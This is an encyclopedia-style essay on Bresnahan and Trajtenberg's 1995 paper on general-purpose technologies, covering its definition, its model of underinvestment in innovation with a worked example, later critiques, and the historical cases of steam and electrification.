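# Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's "General Purpose Technologies: 'Engines of Growth'?" (1995)

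## What the paper asked and how it defined a general-purpose technology

*General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth"?* is an article on the economics of innovation by Timothy Bresnahan of Stanford University and Manuel Trajtenberg of Tel Aviv University. It circulated as a working paper from 1992 and appeared in the *Journal of Econometrics* in January 1995. Historians had long worked with a loose idea that a few technologies, such as the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor, matter far more for economic growth than the rest. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg named these general-purpose technologies, defined them and modeled them mathematically. Such a technology is an input in many industries, keeps improving, and makes its users' own research more rewarding. The paper also argues that ordinary markets produce "too little, too late" innovation around these technologies,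 because the firms that make them and the firms that use them create benefits for each other that they cannot charge for.

### Technical change without technologies

Economists credit much of long-run growth to technical change, but they measure it in a roundabout way. They can observe output, hours of work and the stock of machines and buildings. Whatever growth in output the labour and capital fail to explain, they put down to technical change. The usual measure is total factor productivity, meaning output per unit of labour and capital combined. In the simplest version, output is Y = A × F(K, L), where K is capital, L is labour and A is total factor productivity. If capital earns a third of national income and labour the other two thirds, then

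growth of A = growth of Y − ⅓ × growth of K − ⅔ × growth of L.

A country's output might grow by 3 per cent in a year while its capital grows by 3 per cent and its labour by 1.5 per cent. With a weight of one-third on capital and two-thirds on labour, each input accounts for 1 percentage point of the output growth. Economists count the remaining 1 point, which neither input explains, as technical progress.

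Growth models represent technology as a single number, A, which combines every invention. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg began their 1992 working paper by complaining that economic theories treated technology as a "black box". Economists agreed that technical change drove growth, but their theories hardly distinguished the microprocessor from any other electronic gadget.

Alessandro Nuvolari's *Understanding successive industrial revolutions* (2019) explains that in Robert Solow's growth model, the standard one for decades after the 1950s, technical progress came from outside the economy and arrived at a constant rate. Newer models of the 1980s, including Paul Romer's, tried to explain progress from within the economy. But Bresnahan and Trajtenberg thought the growth models of their time still treated the economy as "flat", meaning that innovation went on at much the same pace everywhere and no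 industry's progress depended on that of any other particular industry. Such a model can represent fast or slow growth, but not the distinct role of a technology like the steam engine.

### Where the idea came from

Economic historians write about particular machines. One of them, Nathan Rosenberg, whom Bresnahan and Trajtenberg cite, argued in *Technological interdependence in the American economy* (1983) that a new technology's contribution to productivity depends on other, less visible technologies around it. He also complained that popular writers had been mesmerised by the drama of a few major inventions, and the steam engine comes first in his list of them. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg adopted Rosenberg's idea of interdependence but put a handful of major inventions back at the centre of it.

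A second precursor came from agriculture. Hybrid corn is maize grown from seed that breeders produce by crossing inbred lines. Zvi Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, his doctoral dissertation at Chicago, called it "an invention of a method of inventing" because no single hybrid suited every locality, and breeders had to use the method again to develop a strain for each one. In Iowa the share of corn acreage under hybrid seed rose from 6 per cent in 1935 to 90 per cent in 1940. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches 1960) showed that parts of Alabama and Georgia did not reach even 10 per cent until after 1948. Griliches warned against blaming southern farmers for the delay, since good hybrids for the South only began to appear in the mid-1940s, partly because seed companies had gone first to the biggest markets. With industries in place of regions, this account contains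 a good part of the later theory, in which the payoff from a shared advance depends on further research by people with their own reasons to do it or put it off.

A more ambitious precursor is Joseph Schumpeter's 1939 argument that basic innovations come in clusters and push capitalist economies through long waves of faster and slower growth. Christopher Freeman and Carlota Perez revived this idea in the 1980s with the "techno-economic paradigm", a set of linked technologies that reshapes production across the economy, such as machine tools, steam engines and iron in the British industrial revolution. Nuvolari reads the literature on general-purpose technologies as mainstream economics catching up with Freeman, and he seems right about the substance. Mainstream economists added models of self-interested firms and market equilibrium, which can be used to analyze whether the firms involved invest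 enough, a question left vague in the work on techno-economic paradigms.

The economic historian Paul David wrote of "general purpose engines" in *Computer and Dynamo* (1989), where he compared the slow payoff from computers with that from the dynamo, or electric generator. David already cited a manuscript by Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, so their work must date from 1989 or earlier. The title page of the working paper mentions a conference in Jerusalem in May 1991. Tel Aviv University and the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, issued the paper in 1992, and the journal article followed in 1995.

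The abstracts of the 1992 working paper and the 1995 article differ. In 1992, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg wrote that steam and the electric motor "may have played such a role"; the 1995 abstract gives both as examples without that qualification. In the 1992 abstract they also promised implications that economists could test with data on research spending and productivity, a promise the 1995 abstract omits. EconPapers, a bibliographic database, counts 285 citations of the 1992 working paper alone.

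### The tree and the generic function

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described the economy as a "technological tree" with two levels, rather than as flat. A few general-purpose technologies are at the top. Below them are the application sectors, the industries that buy one of these technologies as an input. Sectors that use the same technology may have nothing else in common. Semiconductors, for example, go into both hearing aids and aircraft.

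One technology can serve such a mixed group because it performs a generic function, a single basic operation that, in the words of the 1992 paper, "lies at the heart of very many actual or potential products". Bresnahan and Trajtenberg named continuous rotary motion as the function for steam and binary logic as the function for semiconductors. The function is more abstract than any use of it. For example, people buy fans to move air and washing machines to clean clothes, but both machines rely on rotary motion.

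A tree with only two levels is a drastic simplification. Electricity made the electronic computer possible, and the computer made the internet possible, so a realistic tree would have more levels. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg accepted the simplification because it isolates the relationship between the maker of a shared technology and its users.

### The three traits

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg defined a general-purpose technology by three traits, and the electric motor at home can illustrate them all.

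*Pervasiveness* means that many sectors use the technology as an input. Electric motors, for example, are used in refrigerators, vacuum cleaners and food mixers, whose makers compete in different markets.

*Potential for improvement* means that the technology keeps getting better at its generic function long after it first appears. Motors became smaller, cheaper and more reliable over many decades, and every appliance maker could use each of these improvements.

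*Innovational complementarity* is the least familiar of the three, and most of the argument depends on it. It means that an advance in the general-purpose technology raises the return on research in the application sectors, and vice versa. Suppose motors become light enough to hold in one hand. A toolmaker now has a reason to design a portable drill, and if the drill sells, the motor company has a new reason to make motors lighter still. This goes beyond ordinary complementarity, in which cheaper petrol sells more cars, because a better input also makes invention more worthwhile. The 1995 article describes most general-purpose technologies as "enabling technologies", which work by "opening up new opportunities rather than offering complete, final solutions".

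The light bulb illustrates why the definition requires the third trait as well as wide use. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses it as an example of an invention that spreads very widely and then stops contributing to growth. While homes and workplaces are installing bulbs, output per hour rises faster than before. Once everyone has them, output per hour stays at its new, higher level, but its growth rate returns to what it was. If bulbs raised output per hour by 2 per cent over ten years, they would add about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth for a decade and nothing afterwards. The example may be slightly unfair, because the bulb itself improved a great deal, but on this account it did not lead its users to make many further inventions.

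The 1992 paper's definition of an application sector includes the same requirement. The sector must buy the input, and it must also be able to earn a return on its own research, with earnings that rise with the quality of the input. An industry that installs light bulbs and otherwise carries on as before does not meet the second condition. *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2023) distinguishes general-purpose technologies from other useful ones by the loop between producing and using industries, which seems the best short reading of the original.

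### The cotton gin and the felt-tipped pen

Alexander Field, an economic historian at Santa Clara University, doubted that the category was worth having. In a 2011 book with a chapter on general-purpose technologies, he pointed out that a technology can be general without being important, or the reverse. The cotton gin only separated cotton fibre from seed, but it arguably had large effects on total factor productivity and much else. The felt-tipped pen is useful to practically everyone but is only a marginal improvement on earlier pens. Field also questioned whether steam, electricity and information technology have enough shared history to belong in one class.

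The most thorough reply is by Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey (2017), in *General purpose technologies in theory, application and controversy*. They replace the three traits with six characteristics:

1. The technology belongs to a cluster of technologies that support each other, as when engineers use computers to design the chips for the next computers.
2. It enables inventions downstream that would otherwise be impossible or too expensive.
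3. Some of those inventions transform economic, and often social and political, life.
4. It has no close substitutes. For many of its uses no other combination of technologies would do, and without it the whole system would stop working.
5. It has a wide array of applications.
6. It starts out crude, often with few uses, and grows more complex.

The felt-tip pen fails on the fourth characteristic, since anyone without one can use a pencil. But it is not clear that a new criterion was needed to exclude the pen, which also does badly on the original definition because hardly any industry's research becomes more valuable when felt-tips improve. The fourth characteristic may also be harder to apply than it looks, because steam engines competed with water power for a long time.

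Bekar and colleagues answer the cotton gin objection by saying that the theory allows other kinds of invention to have large effects. This is true, and it saves the definition, but it gives less support to the paper's opening claim that a few general-purpose technologies drive whole eras of growth. If a single-purpose machine can raise productivity as much, then showing that a technology is general-purpose is not enough to show that it drove growth. Researchers also have to measure its effect.

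Bekar and colleagues also accept that there are borderline cases. Technologies range from very specific to very general, and the difference between general-purpose technologies and others is "a matter of degree". Economists similarly theorise about monopoly and competition although no exact number of firms divides the two. A technology can also become general-purpose over time. The electronic computer clearly was not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990, and Bekar and colleagues see no point in looking for the year when it changed.

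Their definition differs from the original in three ways. They drop the generic function, because many less important technologies also have one and because they want to avoid fruitless arguments over what it is in each case, such as whether steam's was rotary motion or power that did not depend on location. They include technologies with a single use if most of the economy relies on it, which adds the printing press, the railway and the three-masted sailing ship. They also treat productivity gains as a possible consequence of a general-purpose technology, whereas Bresnahan and Trajtenberg put more emphasis on them.

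This last change affects whether the laser counts as a general-purpose technology. Astronomers, shops and hospitals all use lasers, often for things that nothing else could do, but the laser never caused the economic upheaval that came with electricity. Bekar and colleagues think this is because it fitted into the existing economy, and they still count it as a general-purpose technology. Boyan Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau, who in 2005 included a "protracted aggregate impact" in their own definition, presumably could not. Bekar and colleagues' definition is better on this point, because if a technology had to raise growth to qualify, "general-purpose technologies raise growth" would be true by definition and no evidence could count against it.

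A looser definition also has a drawback, because it lengthens the list. Researchers have proposed the water wheel, the internal combustion engine, the factory system, mass production and chemical engineering. By 1999 David and Gavin Wright worried that history might be too short to hold so many separate revolutions, and they suggested that some were sub-categories of deeper breakthroughs. Cantner and Vannuccini (2012), in *A New View of General Purpose Technologies*, describe a sharp divide between scholars who accept two or three cases since the industrial revolution and those who accept many more. Measurement has not settled the matter. Trajtenberg and Bronwyn Hall tried to identify general-purpose technologies from patent records, but Petralia (2018) judges that their indicators do not fully capture even information and communication technology in the way the theory requires, and finds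 no consensus on a better method.

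## The model: why markets innovate too little

In the 1992 working paper, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg modeled their definition as a game. One player is the producer of the general-purpose technology, which they treat as a single firm, and the others are the application sectors that buy from it. In the basic version, each player chooses once, taking the others' choices as given. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg ask whether the players innovate as much as would be best for all of them together.

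### What each side chooses

The producer makes its technology at a cost of c per unit, sells it at a price w, and chooses its quality, z. Each application sector chooses its own technological level, T. For a maker of personal computers, z would include the speed of the microprocessors it buys, and T the performance of the finished computer. The sector's profit is

π(w, z, T) − C(T),

where π is what it earns before paying for research and C(T) is the cost of the research needed to reach level T. Earnings rise with z and T and fall with the price w, and each further step up in T costs more than the last.

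Innovational complementarity now has an exact meaning:

∂²π/∂z∂T ≥ 0.

A sector gains at least as much from raising T when z is higher, and strictly more if it buys the technology.

A sector keeps raising T until the next bit of research costs as much as it earns. A higher z makes research more profitable, so the sector raises T further. The sector's reaction function gives its best T for each choice the producer makes, and the producer's gives its best z for the users' choices of T. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg assume that a quality improvement wins the producer more extra sales when users' technology is more advanced, so a higher T in any sector gives the producer a reason to raise z. Both reaction functions therefore slope upward. The number of users also grows when z rises or w falls, because more sectors can then profit from buying the technology.

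### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Suppose there are eight identical sectors. Each earns zT(1 − w) and pays T³/3 for research. The producer earns 8wzT and pays z³/3 for research. Production costs nothing (c = 0) and the price w stays at 1/2, so the producer and the sector each get half of the value zT that the sector creates.

A sector's marginal return to T is z/2 and its marginal cost is T², so it raises T until T² = z/2. The producer's marginal return to z is 4T and its marginal cost is z², so it raises z until z² = 4T. Both conditions hold at z = 2 and T = 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

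Someone choosing for the whole group would count all of zT rather than half of it. The conditions become T² = z and z² = 8T, so the social optimum is z = 4 and T = 2. The market reaches only half these levels of quality and technology. After research costs, the total surplus is 64/3 at the optimum and 32/3 in the market, so the market loses half the possible gain.

Suppose the players started at the optimum. With z at 4 but the price at 1/2, each sector would cut T from 2 to 1.41. The producer, facing less advanced users, would then cut z to 2.38. Each cut would give the other side a reason to cut again. T would fall to 1.09 and z to 2.09, and the cuts would get smaller as z approached 2 and T approached 1.

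Zero innovation on both sides is also an equilibrium. A sector earns nothing from research if z is 0, and the producer earns nothing from quality if every T is 0. In this example, even z = 0.02 would be enough to start a climb back to z = 2, but other cost functions could make zero harder to escape. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg show that even the best market equilibrium has less innovation than the optimum, so their argument does not depend on economies getting stuck at zero.

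### Proposition 1

The general result, the paper's Proposition 1, is that for any price above the cost of production, the social optimum has a higher z than the market equilibrium, a higher T in every active sector, and at least as many active sectors.

The proof compares the two sides' reaction functions with the socially best ones. A sector that advances its technology buys more of the input, at a price above the cost of making it. Part of the gain from the sector's research therefore goes to the producer, so the sector chooses too low a T for any given z. For the producer, the proof also assumes that a small quality improvement earns the producer no more than it is worth to all the users together. Under this assumption, the producer chooses too low a z for any given T. Because both reaction functions slope upward and lie below the socially best ones, z and T are both too low in equilibrium.

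Bresnahan and Trajtenberg interpret the assumption to mean that the producer's share of the surplus does not grow as quality improves. This is plausible, but they concede that it could fail if a better product let the producer take a much larger share of what its users were already earning. They add that the proposition may hold even then, though they could not work out in which cases. The assumption holds in the worked example because the producer always gets half of the surplus.

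### Why no price solves the problem

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argue that monopoly pricing "is not the villain" when markets innovate too little, and the example shows why. If the price is free to vary, the equilibrium conditions become z³ = 64w²(1 − w) and T³ = 8w(1 − w)². The profits below are after research costs.

| Price w | Quality z | Users' level T | Producer's profit | Eight sectors' profit | Total |
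|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 1.68 | 1.06 | 3.16 | 6.32 | 9.48 |
| 1/2 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 5.33 | 5.33 | 10.67 |
| 2/3 | 2.12 | 0.84 | 6.32 | 3.16 | 9.48 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a price of zero, which here equals the cost of production, users would have exactly the right incentive to do research, but the producer would earn nothing and so would make no improvements. At a price of 1, the producer would capture the full value of its work, but users would have no reason to do research. At any single price, z is at most about 2.12 and T at most about 1.06, compared with 4 and 2 at the optimum. The best price, 1/2, yields only half the possible surplus.

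This is the vertical externality. Economists have long worried that inventors cannot capture the full benefit of their inventions, and they usually recommend giving inventors a larger share. In this model, the buyer and the seller are both inventors, so a larger share for one leaves a smaller reward for the other.

Stronger patents for the producer can therefore do harm. When Bresnahan and Trajtenberg were writing, scholars and industry advocates were calling for stronger intellectual property, limits on foreign competition and looser antitrust rules for semiconductor makers. All of these would tend to let the producer charge more. In the example, raising the price from 1/2 to 2/3 improves the shared technology by about 6 per cent but cuts users' technology by 16 per cent, and the total surplus falls. A rise from 1/3 to 1/2, though, increases it. So the model gives no general case against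 patents, but it does imply that nobody can judge such a policy by the producer's research alone.

### What the sectors do for each other

If 64 sectors use the technology instead of eight, with the price back at 1/2, the market reaches z = 8 and T = 2. Each sector's profit rises from 0.67 to 5.33, although its own costs and opportunities have not changed. With eight times as many sectors, the total surplus is 64 times as large. This is what Bresnahan and Trajtenberg mean by increasing returns to scale, and it is why they expect a technology with many uses to matter for growth.

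The entry of a new sector illustrates the horizontal externality. A ninth sector would raise z from 2 to 2.16 and each existing sector's profit from 0.67 to 0.75. Together the eight would gain 0.67, almost as much as the newcomer's own profit of 0.75, but the newcomer cannot charge them for it. It will therefore ignore their gain when it decides whether to enter and how much research to do. One large and demanding buyer can benefit all other users in the same way, as the American military and some big companies did when they bought chips.

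Quality is a public good for the sectors, since all of them benefit from the same improvement and none of them uses it up. But somebody has to pay for the research behind it, and if the producer recovers the money through its price, the price works like a tax on the users' own innovation. A bigger market doesn't remove that problem. With 64 sectors, the optimum is z = 16 and T = 4, and the market still gets only halfway there.

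### Contracts

The obvious remedy is for the two sides to agree on their research plans instead of relying on ordinary sales. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg consider a binding contract in which the producer and one sector choose z and that sector's T to maximise their joint profit. Such a contract increases innovation everywhere, including in sectors that did not sign it.

That last effect also weakens the remedy. Suppose the producer in the eight-sector example signs such a contract with one sector, while the other seven keep buying at a price of 1/2. Quality rises from 2 to 2.29. The two signatories together gain about 0.89, and the seven outsiders gain about 1.07. Every sector wants such contracts to exist but would rather another sector took the trouble to negotiate them, so there will be too few. Courts may also find it hard to enforce a promise to invent something.

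The contract above also depends on a more basic condition, that the parties know each other. Bresnahan's *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse* (2012) models two inventors whose inventions would be worth more together, but who may never have heard of one another and so cannot bargain beforehand. The first inventor compares the cost of research with the value of its invention alone, plus its share of the joint value multiplied by k, the probability that a suitable partner invention exists and can be found. For example, if the research costs 10, the invention alone earns 8, and the inventor's share of the joint value would be 6, the project pays only if k is above one third. Once the other invention is on the market, k rises because the first inventor can examine a real product. This suggests that contracts would be most useful in the early years of a general-purpose technology, when they are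 also hardest to write.

### Taking turns

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg let the producer and the sectors move in turn, because a game played once can show that innovation is too low but not that it comes too late. The producer releases a new generation of its technology, the sectors develop products that use it, the producer responds with the next generation, and so on. The paper takes its mathematics from *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, III* (Maskin and Tirole, 1987), which models two rival firms that take turns setting their output.

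Each side now maximises the sum of its present and future profits, discounted by a factor δ = e^(−rt) per turn, where r is the interest rate and t is the length of a turn. If δ is 0, neither side looks past the current turn, and they end up at the equilibrium of the one-period game. With a higher δ, the producer takes into account that a better technology now will lead to better applications later, which will increase its sales. The sectors reason in the same way about the producer. Both sides then innovate more at each turn and settle at a higher level of technology.

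Bresnahan and Trajtenberg interpret δ as measuring how well each side can forecast the other's technology. Some of the work on a new product has to wait until the other side has finished, but some can begin earlier if the developers know what is coming, as when a chip company announces its plans. Good information therefore shortens the effective turn and raises δ. With an interest rate of 10 per cent and a development time of three years, δ is 0.74 if all the work has to wait and 0.90 if only a third does. Arrangements that help firms share their plans would therefore raise innovation on both sides, even without a contract.

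Bresnahan and Trajtenberg admit that this is a simplification. In their model, firms with poor information wait longer and discount the future more heavily. In reality, such firms also guess wrong and may spend years developing products for a technology that never arrives.

The theorem that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg borrow also fits their model less closely than they suggest. Maskin and Tirole proved that output rises with δ when profit functions are quadratic and the firms are rivals, so that each cuts back when the other expands. A producer and its users instead respond to each other's advances by doing more. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call this difference a technicality. The intuition does still seem to hold, because in both settings a player that does more now provokes a response that benefits it later. The size of the effect is less clear. In Maskin and Tirole's case, going from complete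 short-sightedness to almost perfect patience raises each firm's output by only about a tenth.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg leave research costs out of the dynamic model, saying that they would not change its substance. They liken these costs to the costs of changing output in Maskin and Tirole's model. But Maskin and Tirole found that when the costs of changing output become very large, the outcome returns to that of the one-period game, whatever the value of δ. If the comparison holds, better forecasting would help least where research is most expensive.

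### The productivity regression

In the last part of the 1992 paper, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg try to make the theory testable. They start from the extra value created when both sides advance. If a sector's value is zT, as in the worked example, and z goes from 2 to 3 while T goes from 1 to 1.5, the value rises by 2.5, from 2 to 4.5. Each improvement alone would have added 1, and the remaining 0.5 appears only because both happened. They call this extra value "super-additivity".

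They then adapted a formula that Griliches had published in 1973, in which productivity growth depends on research spending multiplied by its rate of return. Their version separates two kinds of research and adds a term for the interaction between them:

growth of total factor productivity = λ + β₁G + β₂S + β₃(G × S) + error.

G is research spending on the general-purpose technology, S is total research spending in the application sectors, and λ is the growth that would have happened anyway. The paper derives three predictions.

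1. β₁ is much larger than β₂, so a dollar of research on the shared technology brings a higher total return than a dollar spent in any one sector. Productivity growth would then depend on where research takes place as well as on how much of it there is.
2. β₃ is positive, and it is higher early in a technology's era than late. Its decline would mark the end of the technology's time as an "engine of growth".
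3. Countries where firms cooperate more, or share technological information better, have both larger coefficients and more research spending.

The prediction about β₃ is the most distinctive, because it follows directly from innovational complementarity. The prediction about β₁ and β₂ is weaker than it looks. It rests on the argument that the producer's research benefits every sector, while a sector's research spills over mainly to the producer. But a producer with more customers also does more research, continuing until the last dollar just pays for itself. In the worked example these two effects cancel. At a price of 1/2, an extra dollar of research brings 2 dollars of direct gain, before subtracting its cost, whether the producer or a sector spends it. At a price of 1/3, the producer's dollar brings 3 dollars and the sector's brings 1.50, and at a price of 2/3 the figures are reversed.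 So in this example the prediction holds only if the producer captures less than half the value, a condition Bresnahan and Trajtenberg do not mention.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described the equation as estimable "in principle" and left the estimation for later work. They said the data would be difficult to obtain, because a researcher would have to identify most of the sectors that use a technology and find out what each spends on research. The 1995 abstract omits the earlier promise of testable implications, but Bekar and colleagues report that the article mentions patents as a way to estimate variables in the reaction functions.

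The later studies that Bekar and colleagues review mostly address other questions. Some use patents to test whether a particular technology is general-purpose, and others look for slowdowns and surges in national productivity. *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, for example, uses data on electricity in the factories of five countries to look for a productivity bonus that many later models predict. This test is relevant to those models, but it cannot show whether β₃ is positive or shrinks over time.

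### From one cluster to the whole economy

The largest gap in the argument is between the model and economy-wide growth, the subject of the paper's title. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg modelled one general-purpose technology and its users, and they acknowledge that they inferred the consequences for national growth without modelling the rest of the economy. They reason that if a technology spreads to enough sectors, its producers and users make up much of the economy, so their growth is roughly the economy's growth.

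That may be reasonable for a technology as widespread as electricity became, but it is more doubtful for the early decades, when few sectors use the technology. The model also assumes that the cost of research depends only on how far a firm wants to advance. In a real economy, a boom in one technology draws engineers and capital away from other industries, and their progress may slow. To study such effects, economists need a model of the whole economy, and Trajtenberg went on to build some with Elhanan Helpman. In the model in *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Helpman and Trajtenberg, 1996), each sector's adoption sets off a two-phase cycle of growth.

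## Steam and electricity: the cases from history

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg gave steam and electricity about two pages of their 1992 paper, as illustrations of the theory rather than tests of it. Economists and historians have since tried to measure both cases. Electricity fits the theory better than steam does, though neither fits it neatly.

### What the steam engine supplied

In the 1992 paper, the steam engine's generic function is continuous rotary motion, which the electric motor later took over. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg found it remarkable that so many jobs could use a turning shaft, since watching a person sew, polish or cut by hand would not naturally suggest one. In many of these jobs, machines became profitable only after engines had become much cheaper and better, and firms did not put real ingenuity into adapting the work to rotary power until then.

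But the first steam engines did not produce rotary motion. Thomas Newcomen's engine, which came before James Watt's, moved up and down to pump water out of mines. Bekar and colleagues side with the historians who criticised the paper on this point. They add that people had known for centuries how to turn up-and-down motion into rotary motion, so steam can hardly be credited with it. Steam's key function may instead have been to provide power that did not depend on location, since an engine needs only fuel and some water, whereas a waterwheel needs a suitable river.

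Both rotary motion and power in any location describe what the later steam engines supplied, but the choice of description affects where a researcher should look for innovational complementarity. If the function was rotary motion, the complementary innovations should be new machines for the shaft to drive. If it was power in any location, they should include building factories in new places and in new ways.

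### How much steam added to British growth

In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimates steam's contribution to growth in British output per worker between 1760 and 1910 by adding two effects. The first is the growth of steam horsepower per worker, weighted by the share of national income that went to the owners of steam engines. The second is the saving from better engines, calculated as the fall in the yearly cost of a horsepower multiplied by the number of horsepower in use.

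Between 1870 and 1910, steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 per cent a year and steam's share of income was 2.2 per cent, which gives 0.09 percentage points of growth a year. The yearly cost of a horsepower also fell, from £7.90 to £4.00 in constant prices. Across the 9.66 million horsepower in use, that saved about £38 million, or 1.84 per cent of national output, which adds another 0.05 points a year when spread over the 40 years. Crafts treated railways in a similar way, because early trains all ran on steam.

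| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam added almost nothing to growth during the classic industrial revolution. Its contribution peaked between 1850 and 1870, 80 to 100 years after Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. In 1830 Britain still had only as much steam power as water power, about 160,000 horsepower of each, and steam engines made up only about 1.5 per cent of the country's capital.

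The main reason for the delay was that early engines burned a lot of coal. Newcomen's engines needed about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour and Watt's needed 12.5, while the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century needed about 5. Engineers in Cornwall, where coal was expensive, had pioneered high-pressure engines early in the century, but these were not profitable in textile mills until the invention of a better boiler in the early 1840s.

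Crafts rightly concludes that steam's impact was never large enough to dominate British growth, but steam was an important source of growth for several decades. His growth accounts imply that output per worker grew by a little over 1 per cent a year between 1831 and 1873, so steam supplied perhaps a quarter of the growth in that period. For most of those decades, the railways contributed more than the factory engines did.

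These estimates also leave out any inventions that steam prompted among its users, which are the effects that matter most in the theory. Crafts doubts that there were many before 1850. He cites the historian Nick von Tunzelmann, who found that inventors had developed all the major advances in textile machinery for other kinds of power. After 1850 the omitted effects may well have been larger. Including them would raise steam's total contribution, but would probably make it appear to come even later.

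### The Corliss engine

In *A General Purpose Technology at Work* (2001), Nathan Rosenberg and Trajtenberg looked for the missing effects by studying a steam engine that George Corliss of Providence, Rhode Island, had developed in the late 1840s. Its valves automatically varied how long steam entered the cylinder, so the engine kept a steady speed when the load changed. Users testified that it cut their fuel costs by a third or more. The steady speed mattered most in cotton mills, where jerks broke the thread, and in rolling mills, where the load changed violently.

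The data survive because Corliss petitioned Congress in 1869, unsuccessfully, to extend his patents. He supplied a list of 257 buyers, with the location and horsepower of their engines. The list covers roughly a quarter of the horsepower of all Corliss-type engines at the time. Rosenberg and Trajtenberg combined the list with census records of 4,716 water-power sites and with county data for eleven northeastern states.

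They estimated the relationship in two stages. In the first, they used each county's characteristics in 1850, such as population, manufacturing capital and public libraries, to predict how many Corliss buyers and how many watermills it had around 1870. Counties with more people had more Corliss engines, but population made no difference to the number of watermills. Apparently, steam users located near workers and customers, while water users located near rivers.

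In the second stage, they tested whether the engines and mills of 1870 predicted population growth up to 1900. Counties with at least ten Corliss buyers grew 0.5 to 1 percentage point a year faster than counties with none, enough to make them about 16 to 35 per cent larger after 30 years. A county with twice the average number of watermills grew about 0.2 points a year more slowly than the average county.

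Some hidden advantage may have attracted both engines and people. To guard against this, Rosenberg and Trajtenberg repeated the second stage using only the variation in engine numbers that the 1850 characteristics could predict. The estimated effect stayed about the same but became less certain. This check is not very convincing, because it works only if conditions in 1850 affected later growth through the engines alone. A county that already had many people, factories and libraries in 1850 had other reasons to keep growing. Another weakness is that only seven counties had ten or more buyers.

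The study gives less support to innovational complementarity than its title suggests. Rosenberg and Trajtenberg searched for cases where the engine had prompted improvements in particular industries. They found repeated claims that steadier power let mills spin finer yarn, but no "smoking gun", so they relied mainly on the move of industry to cities and the larger factories that the engine made possible. Moving a factory is a valuable response to a better engine, but it is not obviously research, which the 1992 definition requires. Relocation also fits the idea of power in any location better than it fits rotary motion.

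The history of Corliss's patents is suggestive evidence for another part of the theory, the warning that stronger patents for a technology's producer can hold back its users. Congress refused to extend the patents, and other manufacturers quickly began to make engines of the same type. By the end of the century, engines of this type were only 10 per cent of those in American manufacturing but supplied 46 per cent of the horsepower. The design might have spread almost as fast with the patents in force, however.

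Steam therefore probably had two of the three traits. It improved enormously, though slowly. It also became pervasive, although in Britain mining and cotton textiles still used almost half of all steam power in 1870, and farming hardly used any. The evidence for the third trait, complementarity, is weak for the years before 1850 and mostly indirect after that.

### From belts and shafts to separate motors

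Electricity spread through factories much faster. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg report that electric motors' share of horsepower in American manufacturing rose from under 5 per cent around 1900 to over 80 per cent by 1930. They argue that more of the gain came from redesigning factories than from cheaper power. Devine (1983) describes this redesign in *From Shafts to Wires*.

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long metal shaft that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Belts carried the motion from this line shaft to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the line shaft. All the shafts turned from morning to night, however few machines were in use. If the engine or a line shaft broke down, a whole room or even the whole factory stopped.

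At first, factory owners put an electric motor where the steam engine had been. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through belts and shafts. The mill now drew its power from a dam some distance upriver, but the factory floor worked as before.

The next step was group drive, in which engineers divided the machines into groups and gave each group a short shaft with its own motor. This reduced the power lost to friction, and an idle group no longer had to turn with the rest.

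The last step was unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Wires replaced the belts and shafts, so managers could arrange machines in the order of the work. Walls no longer had to support heavy overhead equipment, so firms could put up lighter, single-storey buildings. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, add that materials moved through these plants faster and more reliably, and that managers could alter one department without shutting down the others.

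The electric motor is the best historical example of complementarity in the 1992 paper, because better motors made it worthwhile to invent a new kind of factory. It also resembles the Corliss case. Rosenberg and Trajtenberg point out that steam let owners choose where to put the factory, while electricity let them choose where to put the machines inside it. Like the steam engine, the motor supplied rotary motion, but it could do so wherever a wire could reach.

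### Why electrification took decades

American manufacturers probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883, but the large productivity gains came only in the 1920s. David's 1989 comparison of electricity with computers was based on this delay, and his later paper with Gavin Wright explains the delay more fully.

Factory owners were slow to adopt unit drive largely because their old factories still worked. An owner with a sound building full of shafts and belts could not profitably scrap it just because a better design existed. Many owners added motors to the equipment they already had, which gave them only some of the benefits, and group drive remained popular until the 1920s. In that decade firms invested heavily in new plants, which could use unit drive from the start.

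Electricity also had to become cheap. Big power stations with long transmission lines could produce it at a lower cost than a factory's own generator, but they needed many customers. This looks like the horizontal externality, since each new customer helped to justify the larger stations that made power cheaper for all the others. Changes in regulation also helped by letting utilities escape the control of individual towns and build regional networks. The real price of power fell substantially from about 1914–17, and electricity's share of manufacturing power then rose from just over half in 1919 to nearly 80 per cent in 1929.

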